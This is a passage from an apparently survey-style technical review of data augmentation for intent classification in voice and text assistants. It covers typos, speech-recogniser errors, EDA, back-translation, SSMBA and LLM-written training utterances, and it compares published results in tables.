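The results for abbreviations are harder to interpret. The machine-generated abbreviations used in training covered 40% of those that people used in the ATIS test and 74% of those in the SNIPS test. The ATIS abbreviations included travel shorthand, such as "tix" for tickets, while the SNIPS writers used general forms such as "@". After training on abbreviations, accuracy on abbreviated requests was 88.2% on ATIS and 98.3% on SNIPS, and Sengupta and colleagues attribute the gap to coverage. But accuracy on SNIPS was already 97.6% without augmentation, which left little room for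 improvement. On ATIS, training on synonyms also raised accuracy on abbreviated requests to 88.2%, even though the synonyms did not cover the abbreviations. Low coverage probably did limit the gain, but this comparison cannot show by how much.

### What the tuned mixture gained

The tuned mixture raised intent accuracy by about 8 points on ATIS and 13 on SNIPS, averaged over the noisy tests. On the original requests, it lowered intent accuracy by 0.4 points on ATIS and did not lower it on SNIPS, though SNIPS slot F1 fell from 97.0 to 95.8.

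Capitals account for nearly all of the gain on SNIPS. Accuracy on the capitals test rose by 75 points, and accuracy on the other five tests rose by 0.6 points on average. Without capitals, the average gain on ATIS is about 5.5 points, most of it from synonyms and paraphrases. An average over kinds of noise weights each kind equally, however often customers produce it, so a developer should reweight each result by that kind's share of real traffic.

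The uniform mixture gained less, about 6 points on ATIS and 11.5 on SNIPS, but this does not prove that the proportions matter, because the tuned mixture also contained more noise in total. Training on ATIS took 57 minutes with the tuned mixture, 22 with the uniform mixture and 13 without added noise. Adding a penalty for giving different outputs to the clean and noisy versions of a request roughly doubled the training time again and brought no consistent improvement.

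### Training on a recogniser's mistakes

A voice assistant usually transcribes speech with a recogniser before passing the text to the language-understanding model. Unlike typing errors, recognition errors tend to sound like what the user said but mean something else. For example, a recogniser may turn "bye iphone" into "buy a phone".

Nechaev, Ruan and Kiss (2021), in *Towards NLU Model Robustness to ASR Errors at Scale*, addressed speech recognition errors in Amazon's Alexa. Their classifiers chose a request's domain, such as weather or shopping, which is a coarser decision that comes before choosing the intent. For each human transcript in the training set, they added the recogniser's best guess at the same recording and reused the transcript's label, so the method needs no new annotation.

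They tried it on five models and reported relative changes in the semantic error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra slots. On recogniser output, errors fell by 4% to 7.5%. On clean transcripts, a simple classifier based on word counts made 14% more errors than before, while the most complex neural network made 0.6% fewer. With data from the following year, when the recogniser made fewer mistakes, the gains shrank to between 3% and 4%.

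Nechaev and colleagues also trained the model to give the same answer for both versions of a request. Let L_clean and L_rec be the ordinary training losses on the transcript and on the recogniser's version. The combined loss is

J = β · (L_clean + γ · L_rec) + α · D, with β = (1 − α) / (1 + γ)

where D measures how far apart the model's two predicted distributions are. With α = 0 this is plain augmentation. They used α = 0.3 and γ = 1, which puts a weight of 0.35 on each loss and 0.3 on the disagreement. Compared with plain augmentation, this cut domain errors on recogniser output by another 0.8%. Combining it with a network layer that takes the recogniser's confidence into account cut them by 3.7%.

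In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) compared speech errors directly with other kinds of noise. Their toolkit, LAUG, alters the user's side of a dialogue in four ways. It changes words, paraphrases whole requests with a language model, simulates speech recognition errors by running synthesised speech through a recogniser, and inserts disfluencies such as "um" and self-corrections. The table gives BERT's F1 over intents and slots on MultiWOZ, a large set of dialogues about travel and bookings. For the last column, the training set included every kind of noise except the one in that row.

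| Test | No augmentation | All four kinds | The other three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.4 | 93.3 | – |
| Word changes | 91.0 | 92.2 | 90.9 |
| Paraphrases | 88.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 |
| Recognition errors | 82.4 | 89.9 | 83.5 |
| Disfluencies | 86.0 | 92.7 | 85.2 |

Speech errors lowered scores the most, and augmentation recovered most of that loss. But augmenting with some kinds of change gave almost no protection against the others. When one kind was left out of the augmentation, the score on that kind was about the same as with no augmentation at all.

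This looks very different from the strong transfer on ATIS, and the causes of the errors can explain why. On ATIS, reliance on a few words caused the errors on both synonyms and paraphrases. In LAUG, most of the harm from disfluencies came from self-corrections such as "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge". When Liu and colleagues removed these from the test, the score without augmentation rose from 86.0 to 91.1. To handle self-corrections, a model has to learn that the second city replaces the first, which neither typos nor paraphrases teach.

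The scoring of recognition errors is also lenient. If the recogniser writes "lester" for "Leicester", the test's correct answer becomes "lester", so a model gets full credit for marking that word as the destination, even though a search for trains to "lester" may find none.

Liu and colleagues also had people speak 240 requests in their own words. BERT scored 65.2 on these without augmentation and 69.1 with it. This gain of about 4 points is as large as the average gain on the simulated tests, but it recovered only about a seventh of the loss, compared with almost two thirds on the simulated tests. Varied wording remained the most common cause of error, with 21 cases before augmentation and 20 after. The recogniser was the same one that had produced the training noise, so the experiment does not show what happens when a company replaces its recogniser.

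### When the recogniser changes

Nechaev and colleagues tested the effect of replacing the speech recogniser. They took output from two releases of the Alexa recogniser, about half a year apart, and evaluated every model on output from the newer release. The figures are relative changes in domain errors across three domains, compared with no augmentation.

| Added recogniser output | Clean transcripts | New recogniser's output |
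|---|---|---|
| Old release | −0.04% | −1.96% |
| New release | −0.57% | −2.78% |
| New release, without the least confident guesses | −1.33% | −2.81% |
| Both releases | +1.00% | −1.81% |

In these domains, the old recogniser's output kept about 70% of the benefit. Across all domains, however, Nechaev and colleagues report that it made results on the new recogniser worse, and they recommend refreshing the added data whenever practical. Using output from both releases did worse on both tests than using output from the new release alone. Discarding the least confident guesses helped on clean transcripts, perhaps because it removes cases like "buy a phone", where the original label no longer fits the text.

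Switching to an unrelated recogniser is a harder test. In *Interventional Speech Noise Injection for ASR Generalizable Spoken Language Understanding*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on text with simulated recognition errors and tested it on transcripts of real speech. One task, QNLI, is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. With loud background noise, a model trained on clean text scored 70.2%. Accuracy rose to 74.0% when the simulator had learned from the recogniser used in the test, but only to 71.0%, about a fifth of that gain, when it had learned from a different one.

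Jung and colleagues blame the way simulators choose which words to damage. Let z be 1 if the recogniser gets a word x wrong and 0 otherwise, and let t be the word that it writes. An ordinary simulator learns

P(t | x) = Σ_z P(t | x, z) · P(z | x)

The factor P(z | x) captures which words a particular recogniser tends to get wrong, and these differ between recognisers. Jung and colleagues replaced it with a constant P(z), so that every word is equally likely to be corrupted (15% in this experiment). They also favoured replacements that sound like the original, such as "queue" for "cue", because all recognisers confuse similar sounds. These changes raised accuracy in loud noise to 76.9%, better than the simulator fitted to the right recogniser. On a sentiment task in loud noise, the fitted simulator was more accurate, at 84.0% against 82.4%.

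The broader noise reduced accuracy on speech without added background noise, from 90.0% to 86.0% on QNLI and from 78.6% to 60.7% on RTE, a smaller inference task. Both of the other simulators caused the same loss on RTE. Augmentation fitted to one recogniser thus seems to keep some of its benefit when that recogniser is updated, but hardly any when it is replaced. Random errors based on sound carry over better, but a developer whose users mostly speak in quiet rooms could easily lose more accuracy than they gain.

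### Noisy input to assistants based on language models

Prompted language models were trained on enough misspelled text to tolerate some noise without augmentation. Rodrigues and Vas had a synthetic voice read 120 requests from CLINC150, added white noise and transcribed the result with a speech recogniser. At the loudest noise level, where the recogniser got 29% of the words wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.5%, while that of a classifier based on word counts fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. Rodrigues and Vas did not run their fine-tuned RoBERTa on this test, so the results provide little evidence on whether a prompted model handles noise better than a good fine-tuned one.

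Typos affect some smaller open models far more than others. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 such models without task-specific training. Among the 28 that were reasonably accurate on MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests, the loss from typos ranged from 1.3 to 25.9 points. The most accurate model on clean requests lost 11.7 points. The loss from lower-casing was 0.0 points for every model, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case. Ganesh and colleagues did not test capitals, which had greatly reduced BERT's accuracy. On SNIPS, 32 of the 41 models scored above 80%, so that dataset no longer separates models well.

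Many assistants now turn a request into a tool call, which combines an action with its details, much like an intent with slots. In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) tested one 7-billion-parameter model on transcripts from three speech recognisers. The model produced the correct tool call for 82.3% of requests when given correct transcripts, and for 71.9% to 74.9% when given the recognisers' transcripts. They then changed one word at a time in 210 requests. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points when the changed word was one such as "the", by 12.4 when it signalled the intent, by 21.9 when it was a number and by 25.7 when it was a negation.

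Augmentation cannot repair the worst speech recognition errors. If the user says "set the temperature to 22" and the recogniser outputs "set the temperature to 32", nothing in the text reveals the mistake. Training the model to read 32 as 22 would only teach it to misread numbers. The error has to be fixed in the recogniser or by asking the user to confirm.

A better speech recogniser can eliminate the performance loss from spoken input. In *Talk2Agent* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna completed 40.8% of tasks both from typed text and when Gemini transcribed synthetic speech, but only 24.2% when Parakeet transcribed it. Speech also causes difficulties beyond recognition. *From Text to Voice* (2026) compares the same requests as text and as audio, and finds that audio often changes whether a model calls a tool. In *τ-Voice* (2026), the best voice agent completed 51% of tasks with clean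 audio and 38% with background noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking. GPT-5 completed 85% from text, but GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, completed only 54%, so weaker reasoning in the voice agents may explain much of their gap to GPT-5.

Recent work on training with noisy text gives mixed results. In *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a study of event detection in Bangla text, adding noisy transcripts to the training data helped encoders (the model family that includes BERT) more than large language models and narrowed the gap between them. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on perturbed data improved resilience but slightly reduced performance on clean tasks.

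Noisy training data improves general instruction-following only slightly. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned language models on about 123,000 instructions, some of them with deleted, shuffled or misspelled words. On a fully perturbed version of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 scored 68.9% after ordinary training and 69.2% after training on noisy instructions only. On perturbed reasoning tasks, it scored 50.6% after training on clean instructions and 54.8% when half the instructions were noisy. But it had scored 54.9% before fine-tuning, so the noise only prevented a loss that clean fine-tuning caused.

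Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) had less success in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* They used a language model to rewrite written questions in the style of speech, and programs to add typing errors. Spoken style hurt performance more than typos did in arithmetic and programming, but the two were about equally harmful on multiple-choice questions. Choosing from a list of intents is more like answering a multiple-choice question than doing arithmetic or programming. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) likewise finds that typos hurt reasoning more than simple classification.

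Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give its own correct answers when given the spoken versions. Strong fine-tuning raised accuracy on conversational phrasing from 57.2% to 58.3% but lowered it on clean questions from 60.9% to 58.0%. Gentle fine-tuning helped with neither. Letting a model reason before answering worked better for typing errors. In Qwen3-8B, randomly replaced letters lowered accuracy by 7.3 points without reasoning and by no measurable amount with it. Conversational phrasing still lowered accuracy by 5.5 points with reasoning, compared with 6.4 without. When the rewriting compressed the question, as some dictation tools do, the loss grew from 27.0 points without reasoning to 33.5 with it, probably because the shorter version dropped information the model needed.

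## Random word edits and back-translation on small and large datasets

Random word edits and back-translation work on any text. Unlike imitating typos or recognition errors, they don't require the developer to know which errors real requests will contain. Their benefit depends mainly on how much labelled data the developer has and how much the model learned in pretraining.

### Four edits to one request

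Wei and Zou (2019) proposed Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which makes each new example by applying one of four operations, chosen at random. The table shows each operation applied to "I want to change my flight, not cancel it", which is labelled "change a booking".

| Operation | What the program does | Possible result | Correct intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Replaces a word with a synonym | "I want to alter my flight, not cancel it" | Change |
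| Random insertion | Puts a synonym of some word at a random position | "I want to change my alter flight, not cancel it" | Change |
| Random swap | Exchanges two words | "I want to cancel my flight, not change it" | Cancel |
| Random deletion | Drops each word with a small probability | "I want to change my flight, cancel it" | Unclear |

The program keeps the label "change a booking" in every row. The swap is the worst case because it leaves a fluent sentence that a grammar check would not flag.

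For the first three operations, the number of edits is n = αl, where l is the number of words in the sentence and α is the share of words to change. With α = 0.1, a nine-word request gets about one edit. Wei and Zou found that large values of α hurt performance, especially for deletion. They recommend 16 new versions of each sentence when there are 500 training examples, and four when there are 5,000 or more.

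Wei and Zou checked whether edited sentences keep their labels by training a network on product reviews and comparing its internal representations of original and edited sentences. The edited sentences lay close to their originals, so they concluded that most labels still held. This is weak evidence, because a network that ignores word order would also place the swapped request next to its original. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) objected in *AEDA* that deletion loses information and can mislead the model. They inserted random punctuation marks instead, which keeps every word in order, and got better results than EDA on all five of their datasets.

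### More data and more pretraining leave less to gain

Wei and Zou trained two older kinds of network, recurrent (LSTM) and convolutional (CNN), on five classification tasks. With 500 training examples, EDA raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9%, removing 13% of the errors. With the full datasets, it raised accuracy from 87.8% to 88.6%, removing 7% of the errors. Wei and Zou expected EDA to bring little benefit to pretrained models such as BERT.

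Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, compared EDA with back-translation on the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They used six datasets, including film reviews, question types and a sample of MNLI, with between 500 and about 8,700 training examples. For back-translation, they generated six versions of each sentence through German and kept the one that differed most from the original. They gave each method the same number of tuning runs as ordinary training.

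The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The LSTM and CNN rows show Wei and Zou's results for EDA on their own five datasets, and the other rows show the better of the EDA and back-translation results.

| Model | 500 examples | 2,000 examples | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +3.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| CNN | +2.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +0.82 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.22 | −0.01 |
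| RoBERTa | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

The comparison favours augmentation because it uses the better of two methods, but RoBERTa still gained nothing. BERT's average gains depend heavily on MNLI and fall well below one point without it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the edits may have spread cues such as "not" more evenly across the MNLI labels.

They think that pretraining already supplies the variety that these edits add. To test this, they looked at film reviews that the LSTM classified correctly only with augmentation and RoBERTa classified correctly without it. A sample of 100 such reviews contained 206 rare words that appeared nowhere else, compared with an average of 116 for 100 random reviews. Both augmentation and pretraining seem to help with unusual vocabulary. But RoBERTa and XLNet differ from BERT in more than the amount of pretraining, so comparing the models cannot isolate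 the effect of more pretraining.

Longpre and colleagues used only ordinary tests. These can miss a gain under distribution shift, such as the one Sengupta and colleagues got from adding synonyms to ATIS.

### Corrupting a sentence and rebuilding it

Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, looked for random edits that still produce natural sentences. Their method has three steps:

1. Pick a share of the word pieces at random. Hide 80% of these, replace 10% with random ones and leave the other 10% alone.
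2. Have a pretrained language model fill in the sentence, sampling from its predicted probabilities.
3. Keep the original label, or have a classifier trained on the original data assign a new one.

If the program hides "change" and "Denver" in "I want to change my flight to Denver", the language model might write "I want to book my flight to Chicago", which sounds natural but has a different intent. The third step therefore includes optional relabelling, which helps only if the first classifier is accurate enough.

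Ng and colleagues trained each model on one domain, such as a product category or text genre, and tested it on that domain and on others. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Task and model | Domain | No augmentation | EDA | Back-translation | SSMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review ratings, recurrent network | Familiar | 70.2 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| | Unfamiliar | 66.2 | 63.6 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
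| Review ratings, CNN | Familiar | 71.7 | 69.1 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| | Unfamiliar | 67.6 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | Familiar | 84.3 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 85.7 |
| | Unfamiliar | 80.6 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| ANLI, RoBERTa | Familiar | 42.5 | 45.6 | 45.9 | 48.5 |
| | Unfamiliar | 43.8 | 42.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |

SSMBA had the best or joint best average in every row, but most of its benefit was not specific to shift. On MNLI, it raised accuracy by 1.4 points on familiar genres and 1.8 on unfamiliar ones, so the gap between them shrank only from 3.7 to 3.3 points. On ANLI, it helped only on familiar data.

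In Ng and colleagues' experiments on reviews, EDA did worse than no augmentation, even though Wei and Zou had found gains with similar networks. Most domains had about 25,000 training reviews, and most tasks used ratings from one to five stars. Deleting one word can turn a four-star review into a three-star one more easily than it can turn praise into criticism. EDA and back-translation changed the RoBERTa model's accuracy on MNLI by less than a point, much as Longpre and colleagues would predict.

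The results for machine translation varied more. For German to Romansh, a language with about 40,000 native speakers, SSMBA raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation) from 12.2 to 14.7 on blog posts, which were unlike the training text. For a German–English system trained on medical text, SSMBA raised BLEU from 10.2 to 10.7 on other subjects but lowered it from 57.0 to 54.9 on medical text.

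Ng and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for a CNN that classified reviews of baby products. SSMBA improved accuracy on other product categories at almost every training set size, from 25,000 reviews down to 24. A pretrained RoBERTa generated the added reviews, so the CNN, which had no pretraining, may have picked up some of what RoBERTa had learned about English. This might explain why the benefit did not disappear with more data.

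The evidence on EDA under shift is mixed. *Generalized but not Robust?* (2022) reports that four ways of modifying natural language inference training data, including doubling it with EDA, raised average accuracy on other datasets but lowered it on the original one. Ng and colleagues found that EDA slightly lowered accuracy both within and outside the training distribution.

### Assistants with a few examples per intent

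A new assistant often has only a handful of labelled requests for each intent. In *Data Augmentation for Intent Classification*, Chen and Yin (2022) started with five requests per intent and used eight techniques to produce up to 50 more. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the resulting data for an airline with 128 intents and a telecommunications company with 118. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Added examples | Airline | Telecom |
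|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 26.1 |
| EDA | 72.5 | 26.3 |
| Synonyms | 65.0 | 23.3 |
| Back-translation through five languages | 75.8 | 28.8 |
| Rewording by a paraphrase model | 84.9 | 38.8 |
| Random words hidden and refilled by BERT | 63.3 | 15.8 |
| Typos from a model trained on real ones | 87.5 | 30.4 |
| New requests from a fine-tuned GPT-2 | 83.3 | 45.4 |
| Similar requests from unlabelled conversations | 55.8 | 19.2 |
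| A random mixture of all eight | 67.5 | 29.2 |

These gains are far larger than those Longpre and colleagues found for RoBERTa with training sets of at least 500 examples and two to six labels. With five examples per intent, pretraining alone is evidently not enough for the model to tell intents apart.

Adding more examples did not always raise accuracy. Back-translation produced only 2,437 distinct airline requests, because a short sentence has few translations, but it led to higher accuracy than EDA, which produced 6,280. Mixing methods did not beat the best single method. The best mixture, which added typos to paraphrases and GPT-2's requests, scored 80.0% and 40.4%.

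Using BERT to fill in hidden words worked poorly because it often changed the meaning. In telecommunications, it lowered accuracy by 10 points, although human reviewers accepted 76% of its output. Chen and Yin found that the generated sentences were always coherent, which may have made wrong labels harder to notice.

Nearly all the accuracies Chen and Yin report are multiples of 1/240, which suggests each test had 240 requests. If so, the margin of error is about six points, so the 2-point gain from airline synonyms could be chance, but the gains from paraphrasing are too large to be. They did not test on requests from a shifted distribution.

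A safer edit is to swap slot values that have the same label. Louvan and Magnini (2020), in *Simple is Better!*, replaced "cheapest" in one flight enquiry with "lowest" or "most expensive" from another. The new request can mean the opposite, but its intent and slot labels stay correct. They trained on a tenth of each dataset, or about 400 requests for ATIS, 1,300 for SNIPS and 3,000 for a Facebook dataset about weather, alarms and reminders.

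With BERT, exchanging slot values raised slot F1 from 89.4 to 90.4 on ATIS and from 89.2 to 90.7 on SNIPS. Intent accuracy rose by about half a point on both. On the Facebook data, where BERT already had a slot F1 of 94.2 and an intent accuracy of 98.6%, neither score improved. Gains in slot F1 also shrank as Louvan and Magnini used more of each training set. Cropping sentences or moving their parts around made little difference to BERT's scores.

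Exchanging slot values still helped larger pretrained models. With the large version of RoBERTa on ATIS, slot F1 rose from 90.6 to 93.2 and intent accuracy from 92.8% to 95.9%. The exchange uses the dataset's own labels to identify words that can fill the same role. Pretraining does not supply those labels, which may be why this edit helped RoBERTa when generic ones did not. Results were worse when Louvan and Magnini used BERT to generate the new values for an older network, because BERT sometimes made substitutions such as "earliest" for "cheapest".

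### Requests from real users

Yerukola, Bretan and Jin (2021), in *Data Augmentation for Voice-Assistant NLU using BERT-based Interchangeable Rephrase*, measured gains on both ordinary and shifted requests. They worked at Samsung on a voice assistant with 63 skills, such as weather and recipes. Each skill's developers had written its training requests. The researchers tested on a held-out portion of these and on 56,820 requests from user trials and crowdworkers. They doubled the training set with each method and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to choose the skill. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

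| Added examples | Developers' requests | Users' requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 82.5 |
| EDA | 99.0 | 89.2 |
| Back-translation through French | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Replacements from a phrase database | 93.4 | 87.6 |
| Interchangeable rephrase | 97.4 | 90.6 |

Back-translation raised scores by only 1.3 points on the developers' requests but by 6.3 on the users' requests, so an ordinary test on the developers' requests alone would have made it look almost useless. EDA raised scores by 6.7 points on both, so the gap between the two sets stayed at 9.8 points. Yerukola and colleagues apparently trained only one classifier per method, so the results do not show how much scores vary between runs.

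Yerukola and colleagues' own method, interchangeable rephrase, treats common phrases as single words, so a language model can replace "how do I make" with "teach me to make" in one step. A phrase and its replacement can differ in length. The model was trained on about 500,000 requests from real users, which the other methods did not have, so some of the method's advantage on users' requests may come from that data. For intents, they tested only on held-out developers' requests, where their method removed 43% of the errors on average across five skills.

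Back-translation helped even though some of its output was nonsense. It turned "barbershop near me" into "the 'Teller' Argile been in close commute for us!"

### Adding what live traffic has and the training data lacks

Random edits mostly reproduce the subjects that are already common in the training set. Le, Garrido Ramas and colleagues, in *De-biasing training data distribution using targeted data enrichment techniques*, instead looked for what was missing from the training data of Amazon's Alexa. They grouped training requests and recent live requests into clusters of similar meaning and gave each cluster k the weight

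w_k = (O_k / T_k) · (T / O)

where O_k and T_k are the numbers of live and training requests in the cluster, and O and T are the totals. If a cluster contains 6% of live requests but only 2% of training requests, its weight is 3, and the program adds more requests like those.

Some of the new requests came from unlabelled live traffic, which an existing model labelled. The rest came from a language model that replaced words in existing requests, much as in SSMBA, but chose easily replaceable words more often. In "set the alarm at nine thirty", for example, "thirty" is safer to replace than "alarm". A filter then kept a request only if a weaker model also gave each of its labels a probability above 0.5.

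The table shows how targeting and filtering affected the semantic error rate when the added requests came from live traffic. The figures are relative changes from the error rate with no added requests.

| Method | German | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −4.6% | −1.7% |
| Without targeting | +1.3% | +0.5% |
| Without the filter | +3.3% | +1.5% |

Even real requests from current users made the model worse when Le and colleagues chose them without considering what was missing, or left in doubtful labels. The effect also varied by subject. The language model's requests cut errors by 21% for German recipes but raised them by 4% for Portuguese to-do lists. Le and colleagues scored the models on general test sets, so the averages do not show how much of the gain came from previously rare requests.

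The filter also mattered on public data. When Le and colleagues trained BERT on 40% of ATIS, adding unfiltered requests generated by the language model raised the intent error rate from 3.3% to 7.0%, while adding filtered ones lowered it to 1.8%.

### Do random edits harm large language models?

Researchers still use EDA and back-translation on pretrained models, often as baselines for newer methods, as in *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025). But in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Yang, Han and colleagues write that simple augmentation such as EDA often makes large language models worse on most tasks, because it changes how often words appear and damages links between distant words.

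The survey gives no citation for the claim, but the passage before it cites Yuan and colleagues, who tested EDA and four other methods. They applied EDA to the base version of T5, which has about 220 million parameters and is tiny compared with current language models. In the abstract, they conclude only that the five methods bring no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

Their detailed results are mixed. On sentiment, EDA raised accuracy on the original Amazon reviews by 0.7 points, lowered it on two shifted datasets by 1.0 and 1.9, and raised it on a third by 0.7. On inference, it lowered MNLI accuracy from 89.4% to 65.6%. Ng and colleagues saw a loss of only 0.9 points with RoBERTa, so a problem in training may have caused part of this drop. Accuracy on a set of legal contracts rose from 37.1% to 46.3% with EDA, but two models without task-specific training also scored 46.3%,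 which suggests that all three gave nearly every example the same label. On toxicity, the scores with and without EDA are identical to two decimal places on all four datasets, probably because of a copying error.

These results give some reason to avoid EDA on T5, but they cannot establish that it harms large language models. Alajrami and colleagues came closer to testing this by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 on noisy instructions. The model scored no lower on perturbed tests than it did after fine-tuning on clean instructions.

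Back-translation changed scores by only −0.35 to +0.17 points in *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026), a study of word labelling in the West African languages Hausa and Fongbe. The method had little chance to help because only the output layer was trainable. The program also copied labels to the translated sentence by word position, which can put them on the wrong words when translation changes the word order.

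## Training utterances written by large language models

Chen and Yin fine-tuned GPT-2 to write new requests for their two companies. Larger language models can do this from a prompt with only an intent's name and a few examples, or just its definition. The generated requests are fluent and cheap to produce, but some fit the wrong intent, and most share a style that real customers don't use.

### From an intent name to a trained classifier

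The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. The developer writes a prompt with the intent's name, its domain and a few real requests, and asks for a new request with the same intent.
2. The language model writes the request. The developer repeats the call until each intent has enough of them.
3. A filter removes duplicates and requests whose label looks doubtful.
4. The developer fine-tunes a small classifier, such as BERT, on the real and generated requests together.

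The large model generates training utterances before deployment, and the small classifier then handles customers' requests alone. With a different prompt, the same pipeline can produce counterfactual edits or out-of-scope requests.

In *How DDAIR you?*, Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026) studied this pipeline for assistants with two to five real requests per intent. Mistral 7B or Llama-3 8B wrote ten more requests for each intent. The prompt named only the target intent, so the language model had no information about similar intents to avoid. CLINC150, for example, has one intent for spending history and another for transactions. For spending history, Mistral wrote "Can you show me my spending history on transactions in the last month?" A customer who wants a list of recent transactions might say the same. A classifier trained on this example as "spending history" learns to misclassify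 such customers' requests.

DDAIR looks for these cases with a sentence encoder f, which turns each request into a vector. For an intent y with real requests u_1 to u_n, it computes the centroid

c_y = (f(u_1) + … + f(u_n)) / n

and flags a generated request as ambiguous when the nearest centroid belongs to another intent. The developer can then drop the request, or return it to the language model with the name of the competing intent and ask for a clearer version. Mistral's second rewrite of the example asked about last month's spending on food and transportation, and it passed the check.

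The table gives BERT's macro-F1, which averages F1 over intents so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Mistral wrote the requests, and the BGE encoder checked them. MPGT is a set of conversations with a hospital reception robot, labelled with eight broad intents such as "inform" and "request".

| Treatment of ambiguous requests | BANKING77, 2 examples | BANKING77, 5 examples | CLINC150, 2 examples | CLINC150, 5 examples | MPGT, 2 examples | MPGT, 5 examples |
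|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 56.6 | 71.1 | 75.8 | 85.1 | 62.2 | 75.7 |
| Drop | 51.1 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 68.0 | 81.3 |
| Rewrite up to three times | 57.1 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 85.3 | 65.8 | 77.3 |

Rewriting raised scores by less than a point on the two large datasets, where it required about 30% more calls to the language model. Dropping lowered scores on both. On MPGT, dropping worked best and added about six points, though the test set has only about 200 requests.

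Dropping leaves some intents with fewer training examples than others, which may explain part of the harm. The check also makes mistakes. It flagged "What is the due date for my next bank account payment?" as closer to "payday" than to "bill due", although most people would read it as being about a bill. Correct requests in unusual words also lie far from the centroid, so the filter may discard the variation that augmentation is supposed to add. These mistakes should be more common when each centroid is based on only two real requests. On BANKING77, dropping lowered performance by 5.5 points with two examples per intent and by 0.7 with five.

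### ChatGPT and crowdworkers as paraphrasers

In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023) repeated an earlier crowdsourcing study with ChatGPT in place of the workers. Both the workers and ChatGPT had to reword three example requests for each of ten banking intents, five times per example. In some rounds they also had to avoid a list of overused words.

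| Measure | Crowdworkers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Different words, no forbidden words | 946 | 1,218 |
| Different words, with forbidden words | 1,487 | 1,656 |
| Difference in sentence structure, no forbidden words | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Difference in sentence structure, with forbidden words | 15.5 | 18.4 |

The structural measure is the average number of edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into another's. ChatGPT's sentences were also longer, which probably raises this number by itself.

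A researcher checked every ChatGPT paraphrase and found that all kept the intent. About 5% were oddly formal, such as "Which area has an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters?" for a question about where to find a bank. ChatGPT used no slang or ungrammatical forms, and it never replaced "NY" with "New York" or the reverse. The paraphrases' larger vocabulary therefore did not mean that they better covered how customers write. The open model Falcon-40B did much worse, and sometimes answered a request instead of rewording it.

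To test robustness, Cegin and colleagues took a few requests from each of five public datasets, collected paraphrases of them, and trained BERT on the paraphrases. They then tested it on each dataset's remaining original requests. The table gives accuracy in per cent over ten runs, with training sets of similar size.

| Source of paraphrases | ATIS | Facebook | CLINC150 | SNIPS | Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
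| Crowdworkers | 79.5 | 72.7 | 95.4 | 98.9 | 93.8 |
| ChatGPT | 87.6 | 76.5 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 93.6 |

On every dataset, ChatGPT's paraphrases were about as useful as the workers' or more so, and they cost roughly one six-hundredth as much. ChatGPT may have been trained on these datasets, although fewer than 1% of its paraphrases matched an original request. The results don't show that diversity caused the gains, because Cegin and colleagues measured diversity on the banking requests and accuracy on the five other datasets. The test also involved a fairly mild shift, since the paraphrases started from requests in the same datasets.

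### When the extra cost pays

Language models cost less than crowdworkers, but they are not necessarily better value than older automatic methods. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B with methods such as back-translation and inserting words predicted by BERT. They fine-tuned classifiers 267,300 times on six datasets, two of which were for intent classification.

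Word insertion was the best of the older methods, and paraphrasing was the best use of the language models. With 5 to 20 real examples per label and ordinary fine-tuning, paraphrasing, in the cases where it helped, gave a relative accuracy gain of 2% to 11% over word insertion. With 30 or more examples, the gain shrank to between 0.5% and 4%. RoBERTa gained the least, in line with Longpre and colleagues' results for generic edits.

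Cegin and colleagues conclude that word insertion was at least as good as paraphrasing in most cases, but their published counts seem to include every tie twice. Halving the ties gives all classifiers the same number of comparisons on each intent dataset, 24 on ATIS and 36 on a Facebook dataset (a different one from the 2023 test). With RoBERTa and ordinary fine-tuning, paraphrasing was significantly better in only 4 of the 24 comparisons on ATIS but in 20 of the 36 on Facebook. Word insertion was significantly better in two comparisons on each dataset.

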